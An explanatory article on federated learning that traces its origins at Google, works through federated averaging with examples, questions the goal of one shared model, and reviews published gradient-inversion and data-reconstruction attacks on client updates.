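# Federated learning: keeping data on devices, the goal of one shared model, and how both were revised

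## What is federated learning, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Federated learning is a way to train a machine learning model on data held in many places, such as millions of phones or a handful of hospitals, without first copying the data to one place. Each participant, or client, trains the model a little on its own data and sends the resulting change, or update, to a coordinating server. The server combines the updates into an improved model and sends that out for another round. Researchers at Google developed the method between 2015 and 2017 with phones in mind. They committed to keeping each user's data on that user's device and to producing one good model for everyone, the global model.

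### How a keyboard model trains

A phone keyboard, for example, can suggest the next word using a model, which is a mathematical function that takes the words so far and gives a probability for each possible next word. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system, reports that a next-word model the company trained for its keyboard app, Gboard, had about 1.4 million parameters.

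The loss measures how badly the model did on an example. Suppose someone types "see you" and then "tomorrow". If the model had given "tomorrow" a probability of 2 percent, the loss is high; at 60 percent it would be much lower. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over all examples small. It uses the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Moving every parameter a small step in the direction opposite to its entry's sign therefore lowers the loss.

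Computing the gradient over a whole dataset for every step would take far too long. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one example at random, or a small batch, and steps on the strength of that alone:

$$w \leftarrow w - h\,\nabla f_i(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the parameters, $h$ for the step size, and $\nabla f_i(w)$ for the gradient of the loss on example $i$. Each step takes the same amount of computation however large the dataset is. A single step may point somewhat the wrong way, but the steps are right on average, only because the examples are drawn at random from the whole dataset. Random sampling is easy in a data center, where the company has already gathered the examples and can shuffle them. It is harder on phones, because each one holds only what its owner typed.

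### Data worth having and awkward to store

Although public text is plentiful, Google wanted to train on text from people's phones because people write differently in chats and text messages than in Wikipedia and other web documents. A keyboard model trained only on encyclopedia prose would see few examples of the language people type on their phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) described this difference in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, the paper that named federated learning. They also expected the photos on people's phones to differ from typical Flickr photos.

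Typed text also comes with its own labels. Most practical machine learning is supervised, so each training example needs a correct answer attached, and having people write those answers is slow and expensive. When a keyboard predicts what comes next, the user provides the correct answer by typing it. Similarly, a user who shares one photo and deletes another has labeled both.

The data on a phone is sensitive because it includes everything a person types and every picture they take. McMahan and colleagues wrote of the "risks and responsibilities" of storing such data centrally. They noted that removing names does not eliminate the risk, because someone can match an "anonymized" dataset against other data and identify the people in it. A lesser reason to keep data on the device is its size. *Federated Optimization* (Konečný, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone with a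 large collection of videos. Uploading them would take a great deal of bandwidth, while the size of a model update depends on the number of parameters in the model, not on how many videos the phone holds.

### From 2015 to 2017

The goal of learning from scattered data without exposing it predates smartphones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by researchers from 25 institutions, traces it to cryptographic methods from the early 1980s for computing on encrypted data, and to later work on learning from local data through a central server.

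The closest predecessor to federated learning for neural networks came from outside Google. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, Shokri and Shmatikov (2015) argued against central data collection more sharply than Google's researchers later would. They wrote that companies keep the data indefinitely and that users can neither delete it nor control its use. Courts can subpoena it, intelligence agencies can tap it, and recordings capture bystanders who never consented. Shokri and Shmatikov also argued that companies with a monopoly on data gain a monopoly on the models trained on it, and that hospitals are often not allowed to share records, so they train worse models on only their own patients.

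In their system, each participant trains on its own data, uploads the changes to a selected fraction of its parameters, and downloads parameters that include the other participants' changes. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they reported 99.14 percent accuracy when participants shared a tenth of their parameters. Training on the pooled data reached 99.17 percent, while participants who trained alone reached at most 93.16 percent. The test conditions were favorable, though. There were 30 to 150 participants, and each received a random 1 percent of the dataset, a small but representative sample. One person's typing is not representative in this way, and McMahan and colleagues identified this as a gap in the work. The system was also less private than it appeared. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic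 Encryption* that a server could follow the rules and still learn about participants' data by inspecting what it received.

Work at Google on recognizing a phone's owner by the way they move was also motivated by privacy but used a different method. In *Learning Human Identity from Motion Patterns*, Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) ruled out streaming motion-sensor readings to the cloud, calling it an "impermissible threat" to users' privacy and a legal danger to the provider. But they built their base model centrally, from months of data that 1,500 volunteers had agreed to provide. Each new user's phone then adjusted a copy of this model with a few samples of the user's own movements. These adjustments were not used to improve the base model for others.

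Sending the improvement back is what the next paper proposed. Konečný, McMahan and Ramage (2015), in *Federated Optimization*, a short forerunner of the 2016 paper with the same main title, set the goal of "a high-quality centralized model" from data that stays on users' devices. They described a setting that existing methods could not handle:

- There are more devices than there are examples on a typical device.
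- Some devices hold many times more data than others.
- The data is non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that it differs in kind from device to device and no device has a representative sample.

They also assumed that a phone might communicate with the server only once a day, so an algorithm had to work with few rounds of communication.

To test this, they took 10,000 authors on a large social network, treated each as a separate device, and trained a simple model to predict whether a post would get a comment. Every author had at least 100 posts, and they trained on the earliest three quarters, which gave each device between 75 and 9,000 training examples. Two existing algorithms designed to save communication failed to converge, and a third was slower than plain gradient descent. The new algorithm came close to the best attainable result within a few rounds. This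 result was encouraging, but the model was a logistic regression, which is far simpler than a neural network, and the paper offered no theory for why the algorithm worked.

In February 2016 McMahan and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in a preprint that introduced the term "federated learning", after the "loose federation" of devices that does the training. Their algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), has each phone take several training steps before the server averages the results, which reduces communication.

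*Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017), a post on Google's research blog, introduced the method to the public on April 6, 2017, and announced that the company was testing it in Gboard. The test covered search suggestions, not yet next-word prediction. When Gboard suggested a query, the phone stored the context and whether the user clicked on the suggestion. Later, while idle, plugged in and on a free wireless connection, the phone trained the model on that history and sent an update. Gboard had over 1 billion installs in 2018, according to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018).

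Google then used federated learning to predict the next word a user would type. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, Google's own paper, reports that five days of training on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users produced a model whose first suggestion was right 16.4 percent of the time, compared with 13.0 percent for an older statistical model. The new model matched a neural network that Google had trained on servers, and it did better than both in live tests with users. These results gave some support to the founders' belief that data on users' devices would be useful for training, at least for keyboards.

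McMahan and Ramage did not present federated learning as a replacement for ordinary training. Recognizing dog breeds requires carefully labeled pictures, which phone use does not supply, and the email used to train Gmail's spam filter is already in the cloud. They also said that a phone could immediately use the copy of the model it had just improved, giving its user a more personal experience. But in the usual practice that Avent and colleagues described two years later, the copies on phones during training are temporary, and users see predictions only from a model that has passed testing and been released gradually.

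### What the founders promised and what they conceded

McMahan and colleagues called their method a direct application of "focused collection", or data minimization, a principle they took from the White House's *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World* (2012). That report proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights with seven principles. Under the sixth, focused collection, companies should collect "only as much personal data as they need" for purposes that fit the context in which people gave it, and should delete or de-identify it once they no longer need it. The report was not binding, but the Obama administration asked Congress to write the principles into law.

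Google's researchers applied the principle more strictly than it requires. The principle limits how much data a company collects and how long it keeps it, but does not restrict where the computing takes place. The White House even cited search engines as an example of acceptable wide collection, provided their purposes are clear and they keep people's queries no longer than those purposes require. A keyboard company could perhaps have defended a log of typed text on the same ground. Under the stricter reading behind federated learning, a company that wants to improve a model needs only an update, so it should not collect the text.

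According to McMahan and colleagues, the server receives only updates, never a client's training data. It does not need to keep an update after applying it or identify the phone that sent it. They also say that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will generally contain much less. The first part of that claim follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem that a computation cannot add information about its input. This is a weak guarantee, since an update that revealed all the data would satisfy it. Stronger reassurance depends on the claim that updates generally contain much less information, and the paper gave no measurement to support it.

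Its own footnote gave a counterexample. If a model represents a text only by which words occur in it, and a phone sends the gradient for all its data, the nonzero entries reveal exactly which words the user has typed. The logistic regression in the 2015 experiment was a model of this kind. The footnote described attacks on denser networks, and on sums over many gradients, as harder but still possible.

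McMahan and colleagues also conceded that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required", and in October 2016 Konečný and colleagues added that, depending on the model and the algorithm, updates "may still contain private information". Both papers nonetheless say that federated learning can limit the attack surface to the device alone, whereas ordinary training exposes both the device and the cloud. This is hard to reconcile with the need to trust the server. It is best read as a claim about stored data, since a thief who broke into the server would find no archive of messages there.

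The founders knew of two stronger protections but left them for later. One was differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a system releases. Konečný and colleagues had written in 2015 that machine learning on devices would need it. The other was secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets a server see the combined total of many updates but not any individual update. McMahan and Ramage reported in April 2017 that Google had designed such a protocol and that they expected to deploy it "in the near future". Encryption already protected the updates on their way to Google, but until the protocol was in place, users had to trust Google not to inspect a phone's update before averaging it.

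The announcement was less guarded than the papers, promising smarter models "all while ensuring privacy". At least one outside reader took it that way. The blog post *Paper summary* (2017) noted that the news had received little attention, called it "potentially transformative", and told smartphone users that "your privacy is preserved since your data remains on your device". The papers had avoided claiming that privacy follows from keeping data on the device.

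### Phones and institutions

Federated learning soon spread beyond phones. Avent and colleagues named its two main settings. Cross-device federated learning runs on a very large number of phones or other devices. Cross-silo federated learning joins a few organizations that want a common model but cannot share their data directly, for legal reasons or to protect confidential information. Besides Google's products, their cross-device examples include Apple's QuickType keyboard and its "Hey Siri" detector. For the cross-silo setting, they list proposals in drug discovery, health records and reinsurance.

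| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Up to 10 billion devices | Typically 2 to 100 organizations or data centers |
| Availability | Only a fraction at any one time, often varying with the time of day | Almost always |
| Reliability | 5 percent or more expected to drop out of a round | Relatively reliable |
| Identity | The server cannot address a particular client | Each client has a name |
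| Memory between rounds | None; a client probably takes part only once | A client can take part in every round and build on earlier ones |
| Division of the data | Each client holds different examples | Different examples, or different facts about the same people |

The last row could describe a bank and a shop in the same town that share many customers, where the bank has data on their income and the shop has data on their purchases. Training on such data requires a different design, in which the two exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of model parameters.

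Avent and colleagues describe a typical cross-device project as having a million or more devices, of which the server picks between 50 and 5,000 for each round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Perhaps 100,000 to 10 million devices take part in total, so many of the people who use the model will have contributed nothing to it. The server also cannot recognize a returning phone, so it cannot keep a separate model for the phone's owner. It can do this for a hospital in a cross-silo project, because the hospital takes part in every round under its own name.

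## What did the goal of one shared model assume?

In 2015 Konečný and colleagues wrote of their new setting that "the goal remains to train a high-quality centralized model". They changed where the training data sits but kept the purpose of training in a data center, which is to find one set of parameters that does well on everyone's data taken together. McMahan and Ramage also took this goal as given in 2017, when they told the public that phones would learn "a shared prediction model".

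### The objective

Konečný and colleagues wrote that quantity as a weighted sum over clients, and the later Google papers reused it:

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, F_k(w), \qquad F_k(w) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in P_k} f_i(w)$$

Here $w$ again stands for the model's parameters and $f_i(w)$ for the loss on example $i$. Each client $k$ of the $K$ clients holds a set $P_k$ of $n_k$ examples, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all clients. The average loss on client $k$'s data is $F_k(w)$. The objective $f(w)$ is the average of these client losses, weighted by each client's share of the data.

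If you substitute the second formula into the first, $n_k$ cancels, so every example contributes $f_i(w)/n$, whichever client holds it. This makes $f(w)$ exactly the average loss that a company would compute if it had copied all the data into one place. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) explains this equivalence.

Which client holds which examples affects only how hard the objective is to minimize. In the IID case, examples are assigned to clients at random, so each $F_k$ equals $f$ on average and any client's data could represent the whole dataset. In the non-IID case, McMahan and colleagues write, $F_k$ "could be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$", and a client that lowers its own loss may raise everyone else's.

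### Federated averaging, step by step

The simplest way to minimize $f$ is for each client to compute the gradient of its own $F_k$ and for the server to take the weighted average of these gradients, which is the gradient of $f$. The server then moves the parameters one step. McMahan and colleagues called this method FedSGD and used it as their baseline. But every step requires a round of communication. They expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, and computing on a phone's small dataset to take almost no time by comparison, so they wanted phones to do more computation between rounds.

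Federated averaging (FedAvg) rests on a small observation. The result is the same whether the clients send gradients and the server takes the step, or each client takes the step itself and the server averages the resulting parameters. In the second arrangement a client can just as well take many steps before the server averages. One round then goes as follows:

1. The server picks a random fraction $C$ of the clients and sends them the current parameters.
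2. Each of these clients splits its data into batches of $B$ examples and takes one step of gradient descent per batch.
3. The client goes through its whole dataset $E$ times. Each pass is an epoch, so the client takes $E n_k / B$ steps in all. With 600 examples, a batch size of 10 and 5 epochs, that makes 300 steps.
4. The client sends its new parameters $w^k$ to the server.
5. The server averages what it receives, weighting each client by its number of examples:

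$$w \leftarrow \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S} n_j}\, w^k$$

$S$ is the set of clients in this round. The 2017 pseudocode sums over all $K$ clients, although most of them have sent nothing. The version above follows Wang and colleagues and divides by the total for the selected clients only. With one epoch and the whole local dataset as a single batch, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD.

For example, suppose a model predicts every number with a single parameter $w$. Client A holds 300 numbers with mean 2, and client B holds 100 numbers with mean 10. The loss on a number $x$ is the squared error $(w-x)^2$, so the gradient of a client's average loss is $2(w-m)$, where $m$ is that client's mean. Training starts at $w=0$ with a step size of 0.1, and each client takes one step on all its data.

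- Client A's gradient is $2(0-2)=-4$, so it moves to 0.4.
- Client B's gradient is $2(0-10)=-20$, so it moves to 2.0.
- The server computes $0.75 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 2.0 = 0.8$.

The next round starts at 0.8. The clients move to 1.04 and 2.64, and the server's average is 1.44. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 4, so the model reaches 3.57 after ten rounds and 3.95 after twenty. The mean of all 400 numbers is 4, which is where $f$ is lowest, but 4 is a poor guess for either client's own numbers.

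The example also shows how taking more local steps reduces the number of rounds needed. If each client takes ten steps before reporting, A arrives at 1.79 and B at 8.93, and their weighted average is 3.57, the same result as ten rounds of one step each. The match is exact only because the two loss curves have the same shape and both clients take the same number of steps. Usually the average is somewhat off the optimum, an error researchers call client drift.

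It was not obvious that averaging the parameters of neural networks would work. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training two networks to recognize handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, until they were about to overfit. The average of the two was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This was encouraging because every round of FedAvg begins from shared parameters. But both networks had learned from random samples of the same set of images, so the test did not show what happens when clients hold different kinds of data.

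### The experiments of 2017

McMahan and colleagues trained over 2,000 models and counted how many rounds of communication the global model needed to reach a target accuracy on a test set.

For the digits, they used MNIST and divided its training images among 100 clients, 600 each. In the IID version, they shuffled the images first. In the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, so most clients saw only two of the ten digits. They called this division "pathological" and meant it as a stress test. On this data they trained a simple network with about 200,000 parameters and a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with about 1.7 million.

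The second dataset was the complete works of Shakespeare, and the task was to predict the next character of text. Each speaking role with at least two lines became a client, for a total of 1,146. The researchers trained on the first 80 percent of each role's lines and tested on the rest. For comparison, they divided the same training text randomly and equally among 1,146 clients.

The largest experiment was the most similar to word prediction on a phone keyboard. The researchers grouped 10 million public posts from a social network by author, which gave them more than 500,000 clients with at most 5,000 words each. They trained a network with almost 5 million parameters to predict the next word from a vocabulary of 10,000, using 200 clients in each round.

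| Task and target accuracy | Division of the data | Rounds with FedSGD | Rounds with FedAvg (best setting) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple network, 97% | Shuffled (IID) | 1,468 | 32 | 46× |
| | Two digits per client | 1,817 | 497 | 3.7× |
| Digits, convolutional network, 99% | Shuffled (IID) | 626 | 18 | 35× |
| | Two digits per client | 483 | 173 | 2.8× |
| Shakespeare, 54% | Shuffled (IID), equal amounts | 2,488 | 192 | 13× |
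| | By speaking role | 3,906 | 41 | 95× |
| Posts, 10.5% | By author | 820 | 35 | 23× |

On the digits, sorting the data removed most of FedAvg's advantage. McMahan and colleagues were still impressed that averaging networks trained on different pairs of digits helped at all, and called this "strong evidence for the robustness of this approach". That is a generous reading. The table lists the best setting in each case, but three of the eight FedAvg settings they tried with the convolutional network on sorted data were slower than the FedSGD baseline. One needed 1,000 rounds where FedSGD needed 483. With the simple network at the smallest batch size, doubling the epochs from 10 to 20 raised the number of rounds from 497 to 738 on sorted data, but slightly reduced it on shuffled data. Local training makes FedAvg fast, but too much of it slowed learning when clients' data differed this much.

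The number of clients per round also mattered more on sorted data. With the simple network, one epoch and batches of ten, training took 3,275 rounds with one client per round, 664 with ten and 380 with all hundred. On shuffled data, it took 316, 87 and 70 rounds. The researchers used a tenth of the clients per round in most of their experiments.

On the Shakespeare data, by contrast, training was far easier when the text was divided by speaking role than when it was divided at random. This is the best evidence in the paper that non-IID data need not be a serious problem, since real users probably resemble speaking roles more than people who write only threes and eights. But the random division also gave every client the same amount of text, while the roles ranged from a few lines to very many. McMahan and colleagues suspected that the speedup came largely from the few roles with a lot of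 text, where extra local training is especially valuable. If so, the result is more about unequal amounts of data than different kinds of data. They also found that training on this data could stall or diverge with a very large number of epochs per round.

The posts had no shuffled version for comparison, so the 23-fold speedup doesn't measure how much the differences between authors slowed training. Another experiment, on the small color photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, used only shuffled data. FedAvg reached 85 percent accuracy in 2,000 rounds, while ordinary SGD took 99,000 steps, each of which would have required a round.

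All these counts leave out the search for good settings. McMahan and colleagues typically tried 11 to 13 step sizes for each configuration and reported the best. They did the same for the baseline, so the comparison is fair. On real phones, though, each trial takes extra rounds. Kairouz and colleagues later listed this in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* as one of the difficulties of moving from simulations to devices.

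### What counted as success

These experiments report each accuracy as a single number on a common test set. The digit test covered all ten digits, although most clients in the sorted version had examples of only two. A client with only threes and eights needs a model that can tell them apart. The experiment did not measure whether the global model did this better than one the client could have trained alone.

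The researchers could have measured the shared model's accuracy for each Shakespeare role, since they had set aside test lines for every one. Instead, they combined these lines into one test set of 870,014 characters and reported the accuracy on that. Because a few roles have most of the lines, better predictions for the leading parts could outweigh worse ones for many messengers and servants. In the experiment on posts, the 100,000 test posts came from authors who had not taken part in training. This is a sensible way to test how well a keyboard model will work for new users, and Wang and colleagues recommend testing on separate clients for this reason. But it does not measure the model's accuracy for any of the half a million authors whose data trained it.

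The 2017 paper therefore reports how quickly one model becomes good on average, but not how its accuracy varies from client to client.

### Four assumptions

The objective and the way of testing it rest on four assumptions:

- One set of parameters can serve every client well.
- A client should count in proportion to the data it holds.
- Average performance on the pooled data is the right measure of a model.
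- Non-IID data is an obstacle to training, not a reason to train several models.

The first assumption is false for the two clients in the example above, where A's loss is lowest at 2 and B's at 10. *CovFedAvg* (2026) describes minimizing the global objective as "a population tradeoff" for this reason. A neural network is less limited than a single number because it can respond differently to different inputs, so one set of parameters can fit very different people if what they type reveals enough about them. According to *Applied Federated Learning*, the inputs to Google's model for search suggestions included how often the user had seen and clicked earlier suggestions, so the same parameters gave different results for different users. Kairouz and colleagues propose something similar for next-word prediction, with inputs such as the user's frequent words, the app in use and earlier messages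 to the same person. The assumption can therefore hold for users who differ, as long as their differences show up in the model's inputs. It fails when two users supply the same input but need different answers.

Weighting clients by how much data they hold is a choice about whose loss matters. Sun and Tao (2026) explain in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning* that weights proportional to $n_k$ give each example equal influence, while uniform weights give each client equal influence. Uniform weights move the optimum in the two-client example from 4 to 6, and neither value is more correct. McMahan and colleagues did not discuss this choice, although their limit of 5,000 words per author kept the most prolific writers from dominating.

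Weighting clients by how much data they have is still the usual practice. *CRAFT* (2026), which proposes a new way of combining updates, keeps it as the default, and Kuruzov, Vishovan and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the Crowd the Right Question*, observe that the weights are "almost always fixed in advance". But this weighting is not always best, even for accuracy on a common test set. In an experiment on pet photographs, *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) reports that equal weights raised this accuracy by 1.37 percentage points, more than an elaborate method for reconciling conflicting updates did. The clients did not have very unequal amounts of data, since the smaller half already had 43.4 percent of the weight under FedAvg. One dataset is not enough to recommend equal weights in general.

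In FedAvg, clients' influence on the shared model does not exactly match their assigned weights. A client with more data has more batches, so it takes more steps per epoch and gains influence beyond its larger weight. Wang and colleagues describe this effect, which the two clients can illustrate. With batches of 50, client A takes six steps per epoch and client B takes two. If every batch has its client's mean, repeated rounds settle at about 3.1 instead of 4, closer to the mean of the client with more data. Dividing each client's update by its number of steps removes this distortion.

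The third assumption concerns which people the average covers. The formula assumes a fixed set of clients with fixed data, but in a live system the pool consists of whichever phones happen to train. Google intended its search-suggestion model for English speakers in the United States and Canada and selected phones by their language and country setting. *Applied Federated Learning* reports that many phones in India came with the American setting and so were included. They trained mostly during the American daytime, when few American phones were idle and charging, and the model's measured loss rose in those hours. The average therefore included people the model was not meant for, and nothing in the formula could reveal this. Google later corrected the selection. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) went further and questioned whether the pooled data should be the target at all, since the people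 who use a model may differ from those who supplied the data.

The fourth assumption was that differences between people's data were only a difficulty to overcome. In the 2015 experiment on social network posts, Konečný and colleagues also ran their algorithm on a reshuffled version of the data, in which each device kept its number of posts but received random ones. The algorithm did almost as well on the real division, and they concluded that it was robust to non-IID data. The comparison reflects the assumption because the best possible result was to match the algorithm's performance on the reshuffled posts. The same group remarked in October 2016 that a personalized model might sometimes be preferable, but they left the matter for later work.

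### Why one model was a reasonable choice

The most practical reason was that a single user has little data. The devices in the 2015 experiment held 216 training examples on average, even though they belonged to fairly active authors. *Federated Learning for Emoji Prediction in a Mobile Keyboard* (2019), on another Gboard model, reports an average of about 400 sentences per client. In that project's server logs, only about 3 percent of text snippets contained an emoji. If the text on people's phones is similar, a typical user would have supplied around a dozen examples of emoji use, far too few to train a network from scratch. Shokri and Shmatikov had already found that participants who trained alone did clearly worse than those who shared. Kairouz and colleagues agree that federated learning has a clear advantage when local datasets are small and similar, but add that the advantage can reverse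 when clients' data conflict.

A keyboard also has to work on the day someone installs it. A new user has no history to learn from, so the best available model is one that is good on average. The test on posts by unfamiliar authors measured how well a model works for such users.

A single shared model could also be checked before release. Google's engineers could not look at the training data for their small search-suggestion model, so they tested its design on artificial data and a few donated examples. After training, they read through its weights to see whether the values for different kinds of query made sense and whether common features had larger weights than rare ones. They then sent the model to users, with a threshold for how confident it had to be before showing a suggestion. Nobody could do all this for a million models, each trained on data that only its owner could see.

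Keeping the objective of ordinary training also made models easy to compare. A federated model and a server-trained model solved the same problem, so Google could test one against the other and replace the old model if the new one performed better. With a separate model for each user, the engineers would first have had to decide what counted as an improvement. In 2019, Kairouz and colleagues were still asking whether a small gain for every client is better than a large gain for some.

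Finally, one model suited the privacy design. McMahan and Ramage wrote that they had designed FedAvg so that the server needs only the average update, which made it compatible with secure aggregation. To train a global model, the server only has to send the same parameters to all the selected phones and add up what comes back, without identifying any phone. Kairouz and colleagues point out that compression and differential privacy can be built around these two operations, but that some other training methods, such as those in which clients report at different times, may not fit these operations.

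## Does keeping data on the device keep it private?

In plain federated averaging, each client sends the server a separate update, and every client receives the new global model after each round. A phone never sends the text its owner typed, but it calculates the update from that text. Whether the text stays private depends on what the server can work out from the updates, what anyone can work out from the finished model, and how much of the process an outsider can check.

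### Why an update carries information

In the simplest case, which McMahan and colleagues conceded in their footnote, the model is based only on which words occur in a text. It has one weight for each word in its vocabulary and scores a text by adding up the weights of the words in it. A word the user never typed doesn't affect the score, so its entry in the gradient is zero. If the user typed "chemotherapy", the entry for that word is almost certainly not zero, and the server can look up which word that entry belongs to.

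A modern language model is far denser, but it also begins with a table that has one row of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and in many models only the rows for tokens in the training text receive a gradient. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) used this to identify tokens in four clients' text from their combined update. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, they identified 866 of the 921 distinct tokens, with no false positives. The method works less well on models that use the same table to represent input tokens and predict output tokens. On GPT-2, which is built this way, they identified 875 of 906 tokens, but only about a fifth of the tokens they listed were in the clients' text.

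A linear layer can reveal a whole input. Each neuron in such a layer multiplies the input $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds a number $b$, the bias, to give $y = w \cdot x + b$. If $L$ is the loss, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{\partial L/\partial w}{\partial L/\partial b}$$

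whenever the bias gradient is not zero. For example, take an image of three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and suppose that the bias gradient is −0.5. The weight gradients are then −0.1, −0.45 and −0.2. Dividing each of them by −0.5 gives back the three pixels exactly.

With several examples in a batch, the gradients are averages, so the division gives a blend of the inputs. But it can still recover a single input. Many networks use ReLU, which sets a neuron's output to zero when $y$ is negative. An example that makes $y$ negative adds nothing to that neuron's gradient, so if only one example in the batch makes $y$ positive, the division returns that example alone. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) tested this in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* on batches of 100 images, using networks with random weights and 1,000 neurons in the first layer. They recovered between a fifth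 and a quarter of the small color photographs exactly, but only about 5 percent of handwritten digits.

### Attacks by a server that follows the rules

Most image networks don't begin with a linear layer, so an attacker has to search for the input. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) start with random noise as a guess and calculate the gradient it would produce. They adjust the guess step by step until its gradient matches the one the client sent. The attack requires only an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but analyzes what it receives.

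The method produced nearly identical copies of small images, including faces. Zhu and colleagues also used it on BERT, a language model, and recovered three sentences from a conference website with only a few wrong tokens. But the test conditions made recovery easier. The networks had random weights, which they would have only at the very start of training, and the researchers had altered the image network to make its gradients smoother. The largest batch held eight images.

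Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues removed some of these conditions in *Inverting Gradients* (2020). They compared only the direction of the two gradients, not their size, because gradients shrink as a network learns. This let them reconstruct single photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of web images, using the gradients of a fully trained network with 152 layers. The results varied greatly from photo to photo. Two reconstructed pictures of fish were easy to recognize, but the method recovered almost nothing usable from a picture of a black swan.

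They also tried a batch of 100 small images. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognizable, but in a few the object was still clear, and users can't know whether their own picture will be one of those. Taking more local steps didn't protect the image either. After 100 steps, the reconstruction was as good as before. However, that test used an untrained network and a client with only one image, so it is weak evidence about a phone that trains on hundreds of examples.

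### A server that cheats

The server also chooses the model it sends out. Boenisch and colleagues used this to increase the leakage from linear layers. They set half of each neuron's weights to be negative and the other half to be positive but slightly smaller in magnitude. With these "trap weights", few inputs could activate each neuron, so more neurons responded to exactly one example in the batch. On ImageNet photographs in batches of 100, the share of images they recovered exactly rose from 21.8 to 45.7 percent.

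They also tested film reviews from the IMDB website, using a simple text classifier:

| Reviews in the batch | Recovered exactly with ordinary random weights | Recovered exactly with trap weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 100% |
| 50 | 55% | 96% |
| 100 | 25% | 65% |
| 200 | 13% | 26% |

The second column is perhaps more worrying, since it involves no cheating. But recovery falls quickly as the batch grows, and trap weights only slow the fall.

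### Sentences recovered from a combined update

In all these attacks, the server sees one client's update by itself. In November 2026 Shrikanth and colleagues showed that another client can recover text from an average over several clients. Their attacker takes part normally and breaks no rules:

1. The attacker subtracts the new global model from the old one and divides by the step size, which gives the average gradient. Removing the attacker's own share leaves the average of everyone else's.
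2. The gradient shows which tokens the others used.
3. The attacker builds candidate sentences from those tokens, one token at a time, keeping those that fit the gradient and read like plausible language.
4. For each candidate, the attacker calculates the gradient that the sentence would have produced and checks whether the average contains it at a consistent strength.
5. The attacker subtracts the gradients of all confirmed sentences, which makes the remaining ones easier to find, and repeats the search.

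When four clients each trained on 32 sentences of up to 16 tokens from film reviews, the attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word and produced no false ones. From company emails, it recovered text that included names, phone numbers and a home address. The paper's main result is that the attack recovered 80.2 percent of sentences in a setting where earlier attacks recovered none exactly.

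Shrikanth and colleagues report most of the attack's limits plainly. The full version works only on models with a particular internal layout, such as Pythia and GPT-J. A reduced version for GPT-2 recovered 38 of more than 2,000 sentences across all tests, and a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. On Pythia-160M, recovery fell to just over 40 percent with 512 short sentences in the average, and it approached zero in the largest averages. With sentences of up to 96 tokens, a third of the accepted ones were wrong, so the "100% precision" in the abstract does not apply to every test. The attack also failed when the server used Adam, a common method that rescales each parameter's step, though the researchers warn that a modified attack might still work.

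### How realistic are these attacks?

Some researchers think the danger has been overstated. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, strengthened the gradient-matching attack and tested it on modern image networks. They concluded that reconstruction by an honest-but-curious server "appears improbable" in realistic configurations, even when the client trains on a single image. All three object detectors they tried resisted the attack under normal training, but one became vulnerable when clients ran its normalization layers in the mode used for prediction.

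Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of attack in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* and reached a similar view. Gradient matching needs few assumptions but performs poorly, especially with large batches, detailed images and several local steps. Attacks that use an image generator work better in some cases but need a suitable generator, extra data or an unusual type of network. Attacks by a cheating server work well, but clients can detect the altered model.

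This reply is convincing for images under the conditions tested. Valadi and colleagues exclude text, cheating servers and attackers who already know what the clients' images tend to look like, and they say their conclusions do not extend to such attackers. The strongest recent attack succeeded on text, and it needed neither a cheating server nor a separate update from each client. Local training is not a dependable defense against it, since Shrikanth and colleagues found the same recovery in 20 configurations that varied the number of local steps and the step size.

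The objection about scale is stronger. A keyboard round with 50 phones and 400 sentences on each would average over 20,000 sentences. The largest average in Shrikanth and colleagues' main tests covered 4,096, and recovery was already near zero at the largest sizes. A few hospitals or law firms fine-tuning a language model are more exposed, but mainly if they send updates after small batches. A hospital that trains on thousands of records before sending an update would also mix many records together.

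The possibility of detecting a cheating server is less reassuring. *TIGER* (2026), a paper on attacks against language models, notes that cheating may be detectable "when clients can audit the model or protocol". Phone owners can't run such an audit themselves, and the app that could run it for them usually comes from the company that runs the server. Boenisch and colleagues also designed their trap weights to look inconspicuous. Geiping and colleagues described an even smaller change, swapping two rows in the network's last layer. This made images easier to reconstruct and would be hard for a user to notice.

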